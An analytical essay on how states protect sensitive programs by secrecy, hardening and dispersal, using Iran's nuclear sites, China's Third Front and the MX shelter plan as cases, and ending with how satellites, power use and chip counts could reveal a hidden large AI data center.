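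A nuclear program would be less exposed to this kind of attack because it ships so little. Producing the 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in Habib's example takes about 5.5 tons of natural uranium, less than one truckload a year. Such a small flow would be hard to cut off, so a rival would have more reason to watch the shipments than to bomb the roads.

### China's Third Front

China dispersed its industry on a larger scale than Germany, and did so in peacetime. The plutonium plant near Fuling was one part of a second industrial base that Mao Zedong ordered in 1964 and planners called the Third Front. Most Chinese industry at the time was near the coast or in the northeast, where the United States or the Soviet Union could easily attack it.

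The planners' rule for choosing sites was "near mountains, dispersed, concealed", and for the most important equipment they added "in caves". By official Chinese accounts, the program cost about 205 billion yuan between 1964 and 1980, roughly 39 percent of the country's investment in capital construction. Its share was above 50 percent in the second half of the 1960s. About 4 million people worked on some 1,100 large and medium-sized projects.

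The Third Front was meant to duplicate China's coastal industry, so that the interior could make steel, weapons and vehicles by itself if the coast was lost. But the dispersal rule also applied to individual factories, where it split the stages of production among different sites. The Second Automobile Works, at Shiyan in Hubei province, put its workshops in separate valleys along about 30 kilometers of mountains, so workers had to move parts between valleys to build a truck.

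The new base also needed railways through difficult terrain. Tunnels and bridges make up about 40 percent of the line between Chengdu and Kunming, which opened in 1970. Cutting this line would have isolated many factories, even if the enemy had never found them.

The economist Barry Naughton (1988), in *The Third Front*, estimated that China's industrial output in the 1980s was 10 to 15 percent lower than it would have been without the program. Builders had often started before engineers finished surveying the site or designing the plant, and many projects took years longer than planned. In the 1980s, the government reviewed nearly 2,000 enterprises and research institutes and judged that about half were doing well, 45 percent had trouble with things like transport and energy, and 7 percent were so badly located that they could not continue. It later moved more than a hundred of them, many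 to cities.

Jingting Fan and Ben Zou found in *Industrialization from Scratch* (2021) that the rural areas that received Third Front factories remained more industrialized decades later. This more favorable result is compatible with Naughton's estimate, because investment can help the places that get it while costing the country more than it returns.

Nobody attacked China, so its dispersed factories were never tested in war as Germany's were. They might have been worth their cost if war had come, but China had to pay for them anyway, and it was still paying to move factories out of the mountains long after the danger had receded.

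### Why uranium disperses better than a plant

Iran's stockpile of 60 percent enriched uranium is far easier to spread out than a factory. It contains 440.9 kilograms of uranium, held as about 650 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride. As a solid, this compound would fill about 130 liters, less than a bathtub. It has to be divided among containers because too much enriched uranium in one place can start a chain reaction, but a modest number is enough.

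The stockpile is also just as usable when divided. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that, by the IAEA's yardstick, about 42 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium is theoretically enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Iran could split its stockpile into ten lots, each still large enough for one bomb. If an attacker destroyed nine of them, Iran would still have material for a bomb, whereas if it destroyed nine of ten equal enrichment halls, the last would need ten times as long to produce what all ten could.

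But stored uranium still has to be made into a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says that uranium enriched to 60 percent could technically be used in a bomb, though a large and unwieldy one, and that Iran would more likely enrich it further. Iran would need centrifuges to do that, but far fewer than it had at Natanz, because most of the enrichment work is already done.

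### Where Iran's uranium is

The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) says that Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan held Iran's enriched uranium before the June 2025 war. Iran's foreign minister had told the International Atomic Energy Agency that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear material. On 19 June, three days before the American strike, satellite images showed 16 cargo trucks near the tunnel entrance at Fordow. Some observers suspected that the trucks were removing uranium, but the images do not show what they carried, and the trucks could equally have been bringing earth to block the entrances.

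By November 2025 the IAEA said it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material at the sites the war affected, according to PBS. Inspectors could no longer check whether their last count still held. The agency did not name a storage place for the 60 percent uranium until February 2026, when it identified the Isfahan tunnels, according to The Financial Express (2026). That month the IAEA (2026) also asked Iran to let inspectors check the inventory there, because it had seen vehicles at the entrance.

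Grossi has since given two estimates of how much is at Isfahan. The New Arab (2026) reports that in March he said almost half of the 60 percent uranium had been in the tunnels and was probably still there. If that is right, more than 220 kilograms, enough for five bombs, was somewhere else. In late April he said the agency's best estimate was that most of the uranium was at Isfahan. Particle News (2026), summarizing that interview, adds that prewar satellite images showed a truck taking 18 blue containers into one of the tunnels, and that the agency believes they held enriched uranium. Both estimates rest on earlier inspections and satellite images, since nobody from the agency has been inside.

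The agency's formal position is more cautious. In June 2026 it told member states that it could not give any information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts", according to All Israel News (2026). By November, Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, Reuters reports.

The public evidence does not show that Iran has scattered its uranium widely. Much of it may still be in one well-known tunnel complex, where deep rock protects it. Moving it would make it harder to target, but the United States and Israel watch the entrances, and a truck on the road is much easier to destroy than a container deep in a mountain.

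### Where the centrifuges are

Even less is known about Iran's centrifuges. The IAEA has been unable to monitor their manufacture since 2021, so it does not know how many Iran had when the war began. The Arms Control Association thinks some probably survived the June 2025 strikes, possibly at an enrichment plant that inspectors had never visited.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that Israel told the United States that Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain in the autumn of 2025. Albright considers this likely. CSIS says it can neither confirm nor refute the claim from its satellite images. The site was receiving construction trucks at the time, so a few more loads would not have stood out.

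The claim is plausible, but Israel has published no evidence for it and was trying to persuade Washington that the site was dangerous. Even if it is true, Iran may not be enriching uranium there. It may only have put its surviving machines in the safest place it had. That would be the opposite of dispersal, because much of the country's remaining enrichment equipment would be behind a few entrances.

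### The smaller sites of March 2026

When the war resumed in 2026, Israel also attacked much smaller sites. On 3 March it struck one called Minzadehei, on the eastern edge of Tehran. The Israeli military said that scientists had moved there after the June 2025 strikes and were secretly developing a component for a nuclear weapon, according to Le Monde's *Israel Army Says It Struck 'Covert Underground' Nuclear Site in Iran* (2026). JNS's *Israeli strike hits covert Iranian nuclear site* (2026) reports that the site was only partly underground.

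In *Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Sites Signal Resolve To End Tehran’s Nuclear Weapons* (2026), FDD, a Washington think tank that favors strong pressure on Iran, lists three other nuclear targets from the first days of the campaign: the entrances at Natanz, buildings at Isfahan, and an apparent laboratory in a Tehran complex that FDD links to the weapons program. Later in March, the Israeli military said it had hit a site at Malek Ashtar University in Tehran where Iran developed parts for nuclear weapons, according to Fabian's *IDF says it hit Tehran university site used to develop components* (2026).

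These descriptions come from the attacker or its supporters. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* points out that President Trump presented no evidence of a weapons effort when he went to war. It says satellite images of the main nuclear sites had shown some cleanup and continued work at places the earlier strikes had missed. But such images would not reveal a few scientists in an ordinary building, so they cannot disprove the Israeli account of Minzadehei.

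If that account is true, Iran had dispersed the easiest part of its program to move. Designing a weapon component takes specialists, computers and some laboratory equipment, and can be done in a building that looks like its neighbors. But Israel found the site within about nine months, and by then it had little protection left.

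## Choosing a mix when the attacker can watch and strike first

Most governments that fear an attack combine secrecy, hardening and dispersal. A government can use simple probability to work out which combinations help, but its rival can see some of the work and may attack before it is finished.

### The chance that something survives

Let q be the chance that the attacker finds a given site, and k the chance that it destroys a site it has found. A single site then survives with probability 1 − qk. Secrecy lowers q and hardening lowers k.

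A program with n duplicate sites survives if at least one of them does. If c is the chance of common exposure, in which one leak reveals every site, the chance of survival is

(1 − c)(1 − (qk)^n) + c(1 − k^n)

The first half of the formula covers the case without such a leak. The attacker has to find each site separately, so the probability that it finds and destroys them all is (qk)^n. The second half covers the case where a leak has revealed every location, which raises the probability to k^n.

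If the n sites are stages that the attacker must find separately, the program survives only if every site survives, which has probability (1 − qk)^n.

The inputs in this table are illustrative, since nobody can measure them for a real program.

| | q = 0.5, k = 0.8 | q = 0.3, k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Four duplicates, c = 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Four duplicates, c = 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
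| Four stages | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Four duplicates usually do better than one site, but not when the sites are fragile and a single leak is likely to expose them all. With q = 0.3 and k = 0.9, duplicates become worse than a single site once c passes about 0.41. With q = 0.5 and k = 0.8, they become worse only when c is above 0.97, because an attacker who knows all four locations still has only a 41 percent chance of destroying them all. Duplicates therefore work best when each site is partly hardened.

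The comparison is slightly biased against duplicates, because an informant who could reveal four sites might also have been able to reveal a single one. In the worst case for duplicates, if the same leak threatened the single site, its chance of survival would fall from 0.73 to 0.23, well below the 0.47 for four sites. In this model, duplicates do harm only by adding exposure, for example through shipments between sites or records at a shared headquarters.

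In the model, a program also counts as surviving if any site is left. But if the owner splits one plant into four equal sites and only one survives, a quarter of the original output remains. Splitting the plant makes total loss less likely, but it also reduces the average share of capacity that survives. With q = 0.5, k = 0.8 and c = 0.3, that share is 48 percent, compared with 60 percent for a single plant.

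An owner can also duplicate every stage. With q = 0.5 and k = 0.8, and ignoring common exposure, eight sites arranged as four stages of two have a 50 percent chance that at least one site survives at every stage, provided each site can supply either site in the next stage. If the owner runs the same sites as two separate chains, the chance that a complete chain survives is only 24 percent. The flexible arrangement requires more shipping routes.

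Germany's nuclear research in the Second World War shows the danger of running a stage of a program at only one site. The research depended on heavy water from one plant in occupied Norway, and Fuhrmann describes the Allies' repeated attempts to cut off the supply. British commandos failed to destroy the plant in 1942, and a bombing raid in November 1943 set production back by a few months. When Germany tried to ship heavy water and equipment out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them.

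### Walls or spare sites

An owner with a fixed budget has to choose between strengthening its sites and building more of them. Levitin and Hausken (2008), in *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems*, model this as a game in which the defender divides its resources between extra units and protection for each unit, and the attacker spreads its effort over all the units or only some of them. The chance of losing a unit depends on how much effort each side puts into it.

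An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose each side has 100 units of money. Each site costs the owner 10 to build, and the owner divides the rest equally among the sites for protection. The attacker knows where every site is and divides its money equally among them. Its chance of destroying a site is its spending there divided by both sides' combined spending there, excluding construction costs.

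| Duplicate sites | Protection per site | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 47% |
| 2 | 40 | 69% |
| 5 | 10 | 87% |
| 8 | 2.5 | 77% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

Five sites are best here, with half the budget going to protection. Each additional site would leave less money for hardening the others.

The answer changes if the program needs more than one surviving site. Levitin and Hausken measure damage by how far the surviving units fall short of demand. If the owner in the example needs three of its five sites, its chance of success falls from 87 percent to 21 percent.

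Chains of stages favor the attacker even more, because the attacker can concentrate on the stage that is easiest to attack, while the owner has to protect all of them. *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) models the same kind of contest for both series and parallel systems.

### Attacks during construction

These calculations assume that the protection is already in place, but an attacker does not have to wait for it.

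The single site with q = 0.5 and k = 0.8 survives with probability 0.60. If putting it under a mountain cuts k to 0.3 but raises q to 0.9, because a rival can see the digging, the finished site survives with probability 0.73, so moving it looks worthwhile.

Now suppose the digging takes five years. Each year, the rival has a 5 percent chance of attacking and an 80 percent chance of ruining the unfinished site if it does. The site then has about an 82 percent chance of being finished, and its overall chance of survival is 0.82 × 0.73, or 0.60, the same as for the surface plant. If the yearly chance of attack is 10 percent, the overall chance of survival falls to 0.48.

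This somewhat exaggerates the danger, because a raid on an empty tunnel destroys no centrifuges and the owner can start again. But it also assumes that the chance of attack is the same every year, whereas a rival watching the work has most reason to strike shortly before the site becomes safe.

### Barak's zone of immunity

Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister from 2007 to 2013, made this argument about Iran's plant at Fordow and the rest of its program. In November 2011 he said that in less than a year ("probably three-quarters") the program would enter a "zone of immunity" where an Israeli attack could no longer stop it, according to *Restraining an Ally* (2018), a study of the dispute that followed between Israel and the United States.

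The zone depended on more than depth. In a CNN interview quoted in The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb*, Barak said that Iran was adding redundancy and spreading its program over more sites with "many more hidden elements". In the model's terms, Iran was lowering q and k and raising n.

*Will Israel Attack Iran*, a magazine article from January 2012, reports an Israeli estimate that Iran's program could withstand an Israeli attack in about nine months and an American one in about fifteen. Leon Panetta, the US defense secretary, told Barak that Israel could give Iran only "a black eye", while the United States could "take out Fordow".

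The two governments also disagreed about what they were trying to prevent. *Restraining an Ally* explains that Israel wanted to stop Iran from reaching the point where it could quickly build a bomb behind strong protection, while President Obama wanted to stop it from building one. Israel therefore had to act earlier or trust the United States to act later.

Israel did not attack in 2012, although the magazine article predicted that it would. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015) reports that Barak described three occasions between 2010 and 2012 when plans for a strike fell through. In 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States and other powers. It then stopped enrichment at Fordow and resumed it only after President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018.

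#### Was the deadline real?

American bombers hit Fordow thirteen years after Israel estimated that it would soon be too late even for the United States. Barak could reply that the claim was about the whole program, including knowledge and material that no bomb could reach, and Iran still had both after June 2025. But that reading makes the zone hard to define. The Council on Foreign Relations called it "ill-defined" and objected that it would justify attacking a capability that might someday lead to a weapon, even if Iran had not decided to build one.

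Others thought an Israeli strike would achieve little even before the deadline. Meir Dagan, a former head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, said bombing could only delay the program for a limited time. Israeli planners hoped for a delay of three to five years. Rafi Eitan, a former Mossad officer and cabinet minister, expected less than three months, because Israel would hit the entrances and Iran would rebuild them. If Dagan and Eitan were right, the program was already largely immune to an Israeli strike.

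Israel also had a reason to make the deadline sound close. *Restraining an Ally* argues that Netanyahu and Barak created a war scare to get a firmer American commitment to stop Iran by force. They may have wanted both the commitment and the option to attack, as the magazine article's author believed at the time, so the war scare does not show that they were bluffing.

Barak's own timetable also depended on Iran's stock of enriched uranium, not only on the mountain protecting Fordow. In August 2012 Iran turned 38 percent of its more highly enriched uranium into fuel for a research reactor, and Barak said this allowed Israel to consider delaying "the moment of truth by eight to 10 months". The Jewish Press pointed out in an opinion column that the conversion did not stop Iran from fortifying Fordow.

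#### The argument returns in 2026

Netanyahu used the same reasoning to justify the attacks that began in February 2026. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, quotes him as saying Iran had started new underground bunkers that would make its missile and bomb programs "immune within months". In remarks published by the Center for Israel Education (2026), he said Iran was hiding the programs deep under high mountains.

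The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) says there was no evidence for the American claim of an imminent threat. The Stimson Center notes that Grossi and the Pentagon later played down the preventive case for the war. These objections do not refute Netanyahu, because a program can be about to become invulnerable while still far from a bomb. A stronger objection is that the attackers bombed other nuclear sites but not Pickaxe Mountain, where Iran was still building. Either they thought it was already beyond their reach, in which case Netanyahu's warning came too late, or they did not think it urgent.

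### How protection can bring a strike forward

A rival that would otherwise have waited may attack now if it expects protection to make a later attack hopeless. Suppose the rival values stopping the program at 100, in arbitrary units, and its losses from an attack at 30. If an attack has an 80 percent chance of success, attacking today is worth 0.8 × 100 − 30, or 50.

If the rival waits a year, there is a 30 percent chance that diplomacy ends the program, which is worth the full 100. If diplomacy fails, the rival can still attack, and the attack is still worth 50 if nothing else has changed. Waiting is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65, compared with 50 for attacking now, so the rival waits.

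Now suppose the owner starts a shelter that will cut an attack's chance of success to 20 percent by next year. An attack next year would then, on average, do the rival more harm than good, so the rival would not make one. Waiting is now worth only the 30 the rival can expect from diplomacy, while attacking today is worth 50, so the rival attacks today even though the owner is no closer to a bomb. With these numbers, any shelter that cuts the later chance of success below about 59 percent has the same effect.

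The owner could try to avoid this by promising never to build a bomb behind the new protection, but the rival can no longer enforce that promise once the protection is complete. Sobek, Foster and Robison similarly argue that nuclear programs in general change the balance of power slowly, which gives rivals both time and a reason to use force before a program is complete. Their comparison of programs and conflicts across many countries supports this.

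Protection can also deter an attack. If the shelter had been finished before the rival noticed it, the rival would have had no good chance to strike. A shelter that cut the rival's chance of success only to 70 percent would also have left the rival willing to wait. Protection risks provoking an attack when it is strong and takes a long time to build in full view.

An attacker's earlier successes can also give it a limited time to strike. In *Israel’s strikes might accelerate Iran’s race towards nuclear weapons* (2025), Chatham House suggests that Israel struck in June 2025 partly because its raids the year before had weakened Iran's air defenses. Iran could have rebuilt those defenses, so Israel had a reason to hurry even without any new digging. Chatham House also warned that the attack would strengthen Iranians who wanted a bomb, an effect that the example leaves out.

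### When states have attacked nuclear programs

The historical record suggests that a chance to strike is rarely enough to cause an attack. In their data for 1941 to 2000, Fuhrmann and Kreps find that states are more likely to attack a nuclear program, or seriously consider it, when they have fought the program's owner before, the owner is highly autocratic, and the two countries' foreign policies conflict.

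Fuhrmann and Kreps applied this to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012). Most attacks on nuclear sites had come during wars already under way. The only two in peacetime were Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, both of which had fought Israel several times. Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news reports implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war.

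The attack came only after that condition had changed. Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes in 2024, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?* recounts, and Israel attacked the nuclear program the following June. This fits the theory fairly well, although Iran's weakened air defenses could also explain the timing.

Many planned strikes never happened. Fuhrmann's list includes Egyptian plans against Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, American plans against China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994, and Indian plans against Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in the 1980s. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Kahuta and called it off at the last minute.

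These cases are hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that fear of retaliation or condemnation does not deter attackers. India held back partly because its leaders expected the world to condemn them, and the United States spared China and North Korea partly because it feared a damaging war. Causes that matter in only a few cases may not show up in the statistics. Leaders may also give respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds.

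Attackers have usually chosen small programs at an early stage. The Belfer Center observes that states had struck rivals suspected of developing the option to build a bomb rather than those on the verge of having one. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility, so a single raid could be enough. Fuhrmann and Kreps expected Iran's many sites, and possibly unknown ones, to limit what an attack could achieve. Dispersal did limit the results of the 2025 attack, but it did not prevent it. Iran was by then much closer to a bomb than Iraq or Syria had been.

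The data say little about how well secrecy works, because they include only programs that a rival had discovered.

### Showing strength or hiding it

A defender must also choose whether to let the attacker see its protection. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Jun Zhuang and Vicki Bier, 2007) models a government that moves first and an attacker that then chooses how much effort to put in. In this model, the government generally does at least as well by showing its defenses as by hiding them, because showing them can discourage the attacker. But stronger defenses sometimes lead the attacker to put in more effort to compensate, as the United States did when it developed a bomb for Fordow.

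Robert Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007) considers a defender that knows more than the attacker about its own weak points. Strengthening the weakest site makes it safer but also reveals to the attacker which site was weak. Powell finds that if weak sites are no easier to improve than strong ones, secrecy matters more than the added protection, and the defender should divide its resources as though it had no private information. If weak sites are easier to improve, the defender may do better to strengthen them openly. Syria faced a similar choice at Al-Kibar, which it left without air defenses.

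Both articles are about terrorism, and a terrorist who sees a well-guarded airport can attack a train station instead. A state trying to stop a particular program has fewer other targets to choose from, so visible protection has to convince it that an attack would fail or not be worth it.

Iran tried displaying the nuclear capability itself. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) traces how, during the conflict that began in October 2023, Iran used its ability to build a bomb quickly. At first Iranian officials praised this ability in public and hinted that Iran might build a bomb if Israel attacked important targets. According to the article, this may have helped restrain the United States early on. Later in 2024, as Iran's allies and conventional forces weakened, its leaders came to believe the program gave Israel a reason to attack. They tried to lower tensions while quietly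 advancing work on a weapon.

Fuhrmann had earlier proposed that this kind of deterrence works when a state can make bomb material, has much at stake and is not obviously building a weapon. Iran arguably met all three conditions, and Israel and the United States attacked anyway. One failure does not disprove the theory, but it shows the risk of advertising a capability that a rival can still destroy.

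### Why letting inspectors in can be dangerous

Governments often refuse to let a rival inspect a site, even when they have no weapons program to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that an inspection able to prove a site is harmless may also show the rival how to attack it or reveal other military secrets nearby.

Their model has two states, one that could build weapons and one that monitors it. Let λ be the chance that secret work produces a weapon in a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring detects the work if it has not yet produced one. A finished weapon becomes known at once, so the cheater is exposed with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). If λ is 0.1, raising τ from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the chance of exposure from 37 to 91 percent. The states can reach a deal only if some level of monitoring is high enough to make cheating unattractive but low enough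 that the monitoring state would not rather use what it has learned to attack.

Inspections can make a site more vulnerable, and the survival model gives a sense of how much. Suppose a rival has a 50 percent chance of attacking, with q = 0.5 and k = 0.8. The owner's chance of losing the site is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20 percent. If inspections reveal the site's location and layout, q becomes 1 and k might rise to 0.9. Inspections then make the owner safer only if they cut the chance of an attack from 50 percent to below about 22 percent.

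Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq after the 1991 war. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the 2003 invasion. American suspicion was still reasonable, since Iraq had hidden programs before and planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

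The problem is less severe for activities that are easy to check. Enrichment plants and reactors are large and few, so inspectors can check a ban on making bomb material by monitoring a limited number of sites. Designing and assembling a weapon takes little space and could happen on many military bases, so checking a ban on that work requires access to far more secrets. Putting an enrichment plant on a missile base, as Iran did at Fordow, makes even the easier inspections more dangerous for the owner to accept.

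### 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters

The most ambitious plan to combine secrecy, hardening and dispersal was designed to protect an arsenal. By the late 1970s, American planners feared that accurate Soviet missiles could destroy US missiles in their underground silos. According to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*, the plan President Carter approved would have hidden 200 new MX missiles among about 4,600 concrete shelters in the American Southwest, or 23 shelters for each missile.

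The shelters would be hardened and spaced too far apart for one warhead to destroy two. Trucks would carry missiles and convincing dummies between the shelters, so the Soviet Union would not know which ones held missiles. In *Redundancy vs. Protection vs. False Targets for Systems Under Attack* (2009), Levitin and Hausken treat such false targets as a third way to spend a defense budget, alongside adding units and strengthening them.

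The Christian Science Monitor's *More-secure MX systems studied* explained at the time that an attacker would have had to aim at every shelter to attack every missile. If one warhead had an 80 percent chance of destroying a shelter, the Soviet Union would have had to fire 4,600 warheads, one at each shelter, to destroy 160 missiles, or about 29 per missile. Against 200 ordinary silos, it could have destroyed the same number of missiles with 200 warheads, or 1.25 per missile. Each MX was to carry ten warheads, so with the shelters the attacker would have used about 29 warheads to destroy ten, instead of 1.25.

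The plan kept secret only which shelters held the missiles. The number of missiles was meant to be public. Designers included openings in the shelter roofs so that Soviet satellites could occasionally count the missiles, after which crews would shuffle them again. This cleverly addressed the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because a rival could check the total without learning where to aim.

But the whole scheme depended on that one secret, so all the missiles had a common exposure. If the Soviet Union had learned to tell a missile from a dummy, by weight, heat or some sign nobody had thought of, it would again have needed only 200 warheads.

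When Carter announced the plan in 1979, the government estimated that it would cost about $33 billion, or some $165 million per missile. The GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, doubted that the Air Force could meet its cost goals or the planned deployment date of July 1986. It also warned that without limits on Soviet warheads, the missiles might need more shelters, a missile defense, or both. To keep the missiles' original odds of survival, the United States would have had to build roughly one more shelter for every warhead the Soviet Union added. The Senate never approved SALT II, the treaty meant to limit those warheads.

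Opposition was also strong in Nevada and Utah, where most of the shelters would have gone. Opponents there worried about land, scarce water and becoming a target. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981) compared the shelters with the main alternatives, and each had serious drawbacks. President Reagan canceled the shelters in October 1981. He said the plan wrongly assumed that the United States could build shelters faster than the Soviet Union could build missiles. The Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles in existing silos, the kind of basing the shelters were supposed to replace.

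## Hiding a large AI project

A large AI project is much harder to hide than a small centrifuge plant, mainly because it needs so much electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) around the clock. (A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing.) At that rate, a site with 100,000 would draw about 100 MW. Habib's plant of 1,000 centrifuges, which could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, needs about 0.2 MW, or 1/500 as much.

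### Why computing on this scale is conspicuous

A data center turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. A 100 MW site gives off about four times as much heat as Syria's reactor at Al-Kibar would have at full power.

The heat also comes from a small space. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from a nonprofit that tracks AI computing, describes a standard rack, or cabinet, of 72 AI chips. It is a little over 2 meters tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centers. Air can't cool chips packed this tightly, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Equipment outside then releases the heat into the air. Some sites use cooling towers, which evaporate water, and others use chillers, which work like large refrigerators with fans.

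Epoch AI thinks the common comparison with the Manhattan Project is misleading, because a project of this size would be much harder to keep secret today. The plants at Oak Ridge were enormous too, but Germany had no satellites to photograph them. A large workforce is also hard to hide. OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which is planned to use about as much electricity as Seattle, had around 3,000 people on the construction site in July 2025.

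The chips are another signature because so few companies can make them. A country can build basic centrifuges by itself, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced AI chips. Three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest features. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for such chips is infeasible today, so a hidden project has to get its chips from suppliers that other governments can watch.

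### How small a site satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten studied whether states could enforce an international agreement limiting AI development. They conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 MW if the owners are not trying to hide them. Below that size, detection gets much worse because the cooling equipment starts to look like that of ordinary buildings.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
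|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The largest of these sites stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of its size. The computers fit in about 2,000 square meters, and in the United States only 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

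Electricity records are less distinctive. Unlike most buildings, a data center uses nearly constant power day and night, but so do aluminum smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW. A rival government can also take satellite pictures on its own, but it would need the power company's cooperation to see electricity records.

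#### The test behind the 10 MW figure

The 10 MW figure relies heavily on one piece of open research, an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 for identifying data centers in satellite images. In Clymer's test, it identified every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

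Four misses are weak evidence, because a program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The test also had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, so performance could start to fall anywhere in that range. The cooling explanation gives the figure some independent support, since cooling towers only become economical at around 5 to 10 MW.

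Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than finding one in a whole country. Suppose a classifier finds every large data center but wrongly flags one ordinary building in a thousand. If it checks a million buildings, it will produce about a thousand false alarms, and analysts will have to investigate each by other means. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using satellites as a first filter.

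They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. But an owner who deliberately hides a site makes the search harder. They cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. They call this part of their analysis very uncertain.

#### More computing from the same power

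How small a site must be to escape detection depends on its power use and heat, and newer chips do more computing with the same power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 MW for its computers, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW for a site in Nebraska, or 1.2 kilowatts each, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each.

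10 MW of power supports fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents with chips like those at Horinger, but almost 23,000 with the mix expected at Omaha in 2028. More efficient chips therefore make a project of a given size easier to hide, and export controls that keep those chips from a country make its projects easier to find.

### How Epoch AI maps data centers

Epoch AI has shown how much outsiders can learn from public information. Its *Methodology* explains that its researchers usually start with news stories, company announcements, social media posts or other databases. If these give only a rough location, the researchers search satellite images of the area. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found freshly cleared land there with buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while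 looking for a Meta site.

Analysts identify data centers by looking for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, because warehouses and most factories don't have all of these. Then they estimate how much power the computers use by counting the cooling units and measuring their fans. One building at Google's Omaha site had seven cooling towers with two fans each, and they calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure.

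Backup generators pollute the air, so American developers normally have to tell local authorities how many they will install. This makes permit applications useful, and some also include blueprints.

The method can go badly wrong if the researchers misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and first estimated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. Amazon's standard buildings are also a problem because they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips yet have no obvious cooling fans outside. Such a building could well use more than 10 megawatts, so visible cooling isn't a perfect guide even for large sites. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

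In November 2025 the map covered about 15 percent of the world's AI computing, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

Most of the other half is not deliberately hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and on the United States, and it says that it is missing many sites below 100 MW. Most of its discoveries began with something the owner, a journalist or a local government had published. A secret military site might leave no such records, so Epoch AI's success doesn't show that it could find a secret project. An intelligence agency looking for one would have to rely more on images, though it could also use spies and intercepted messages.

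### Counting the chips

A government can compare the number of chips sold with the number it can account for, instead of looking for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be linked to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million went to China and 3.4 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of these could probably be traced too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

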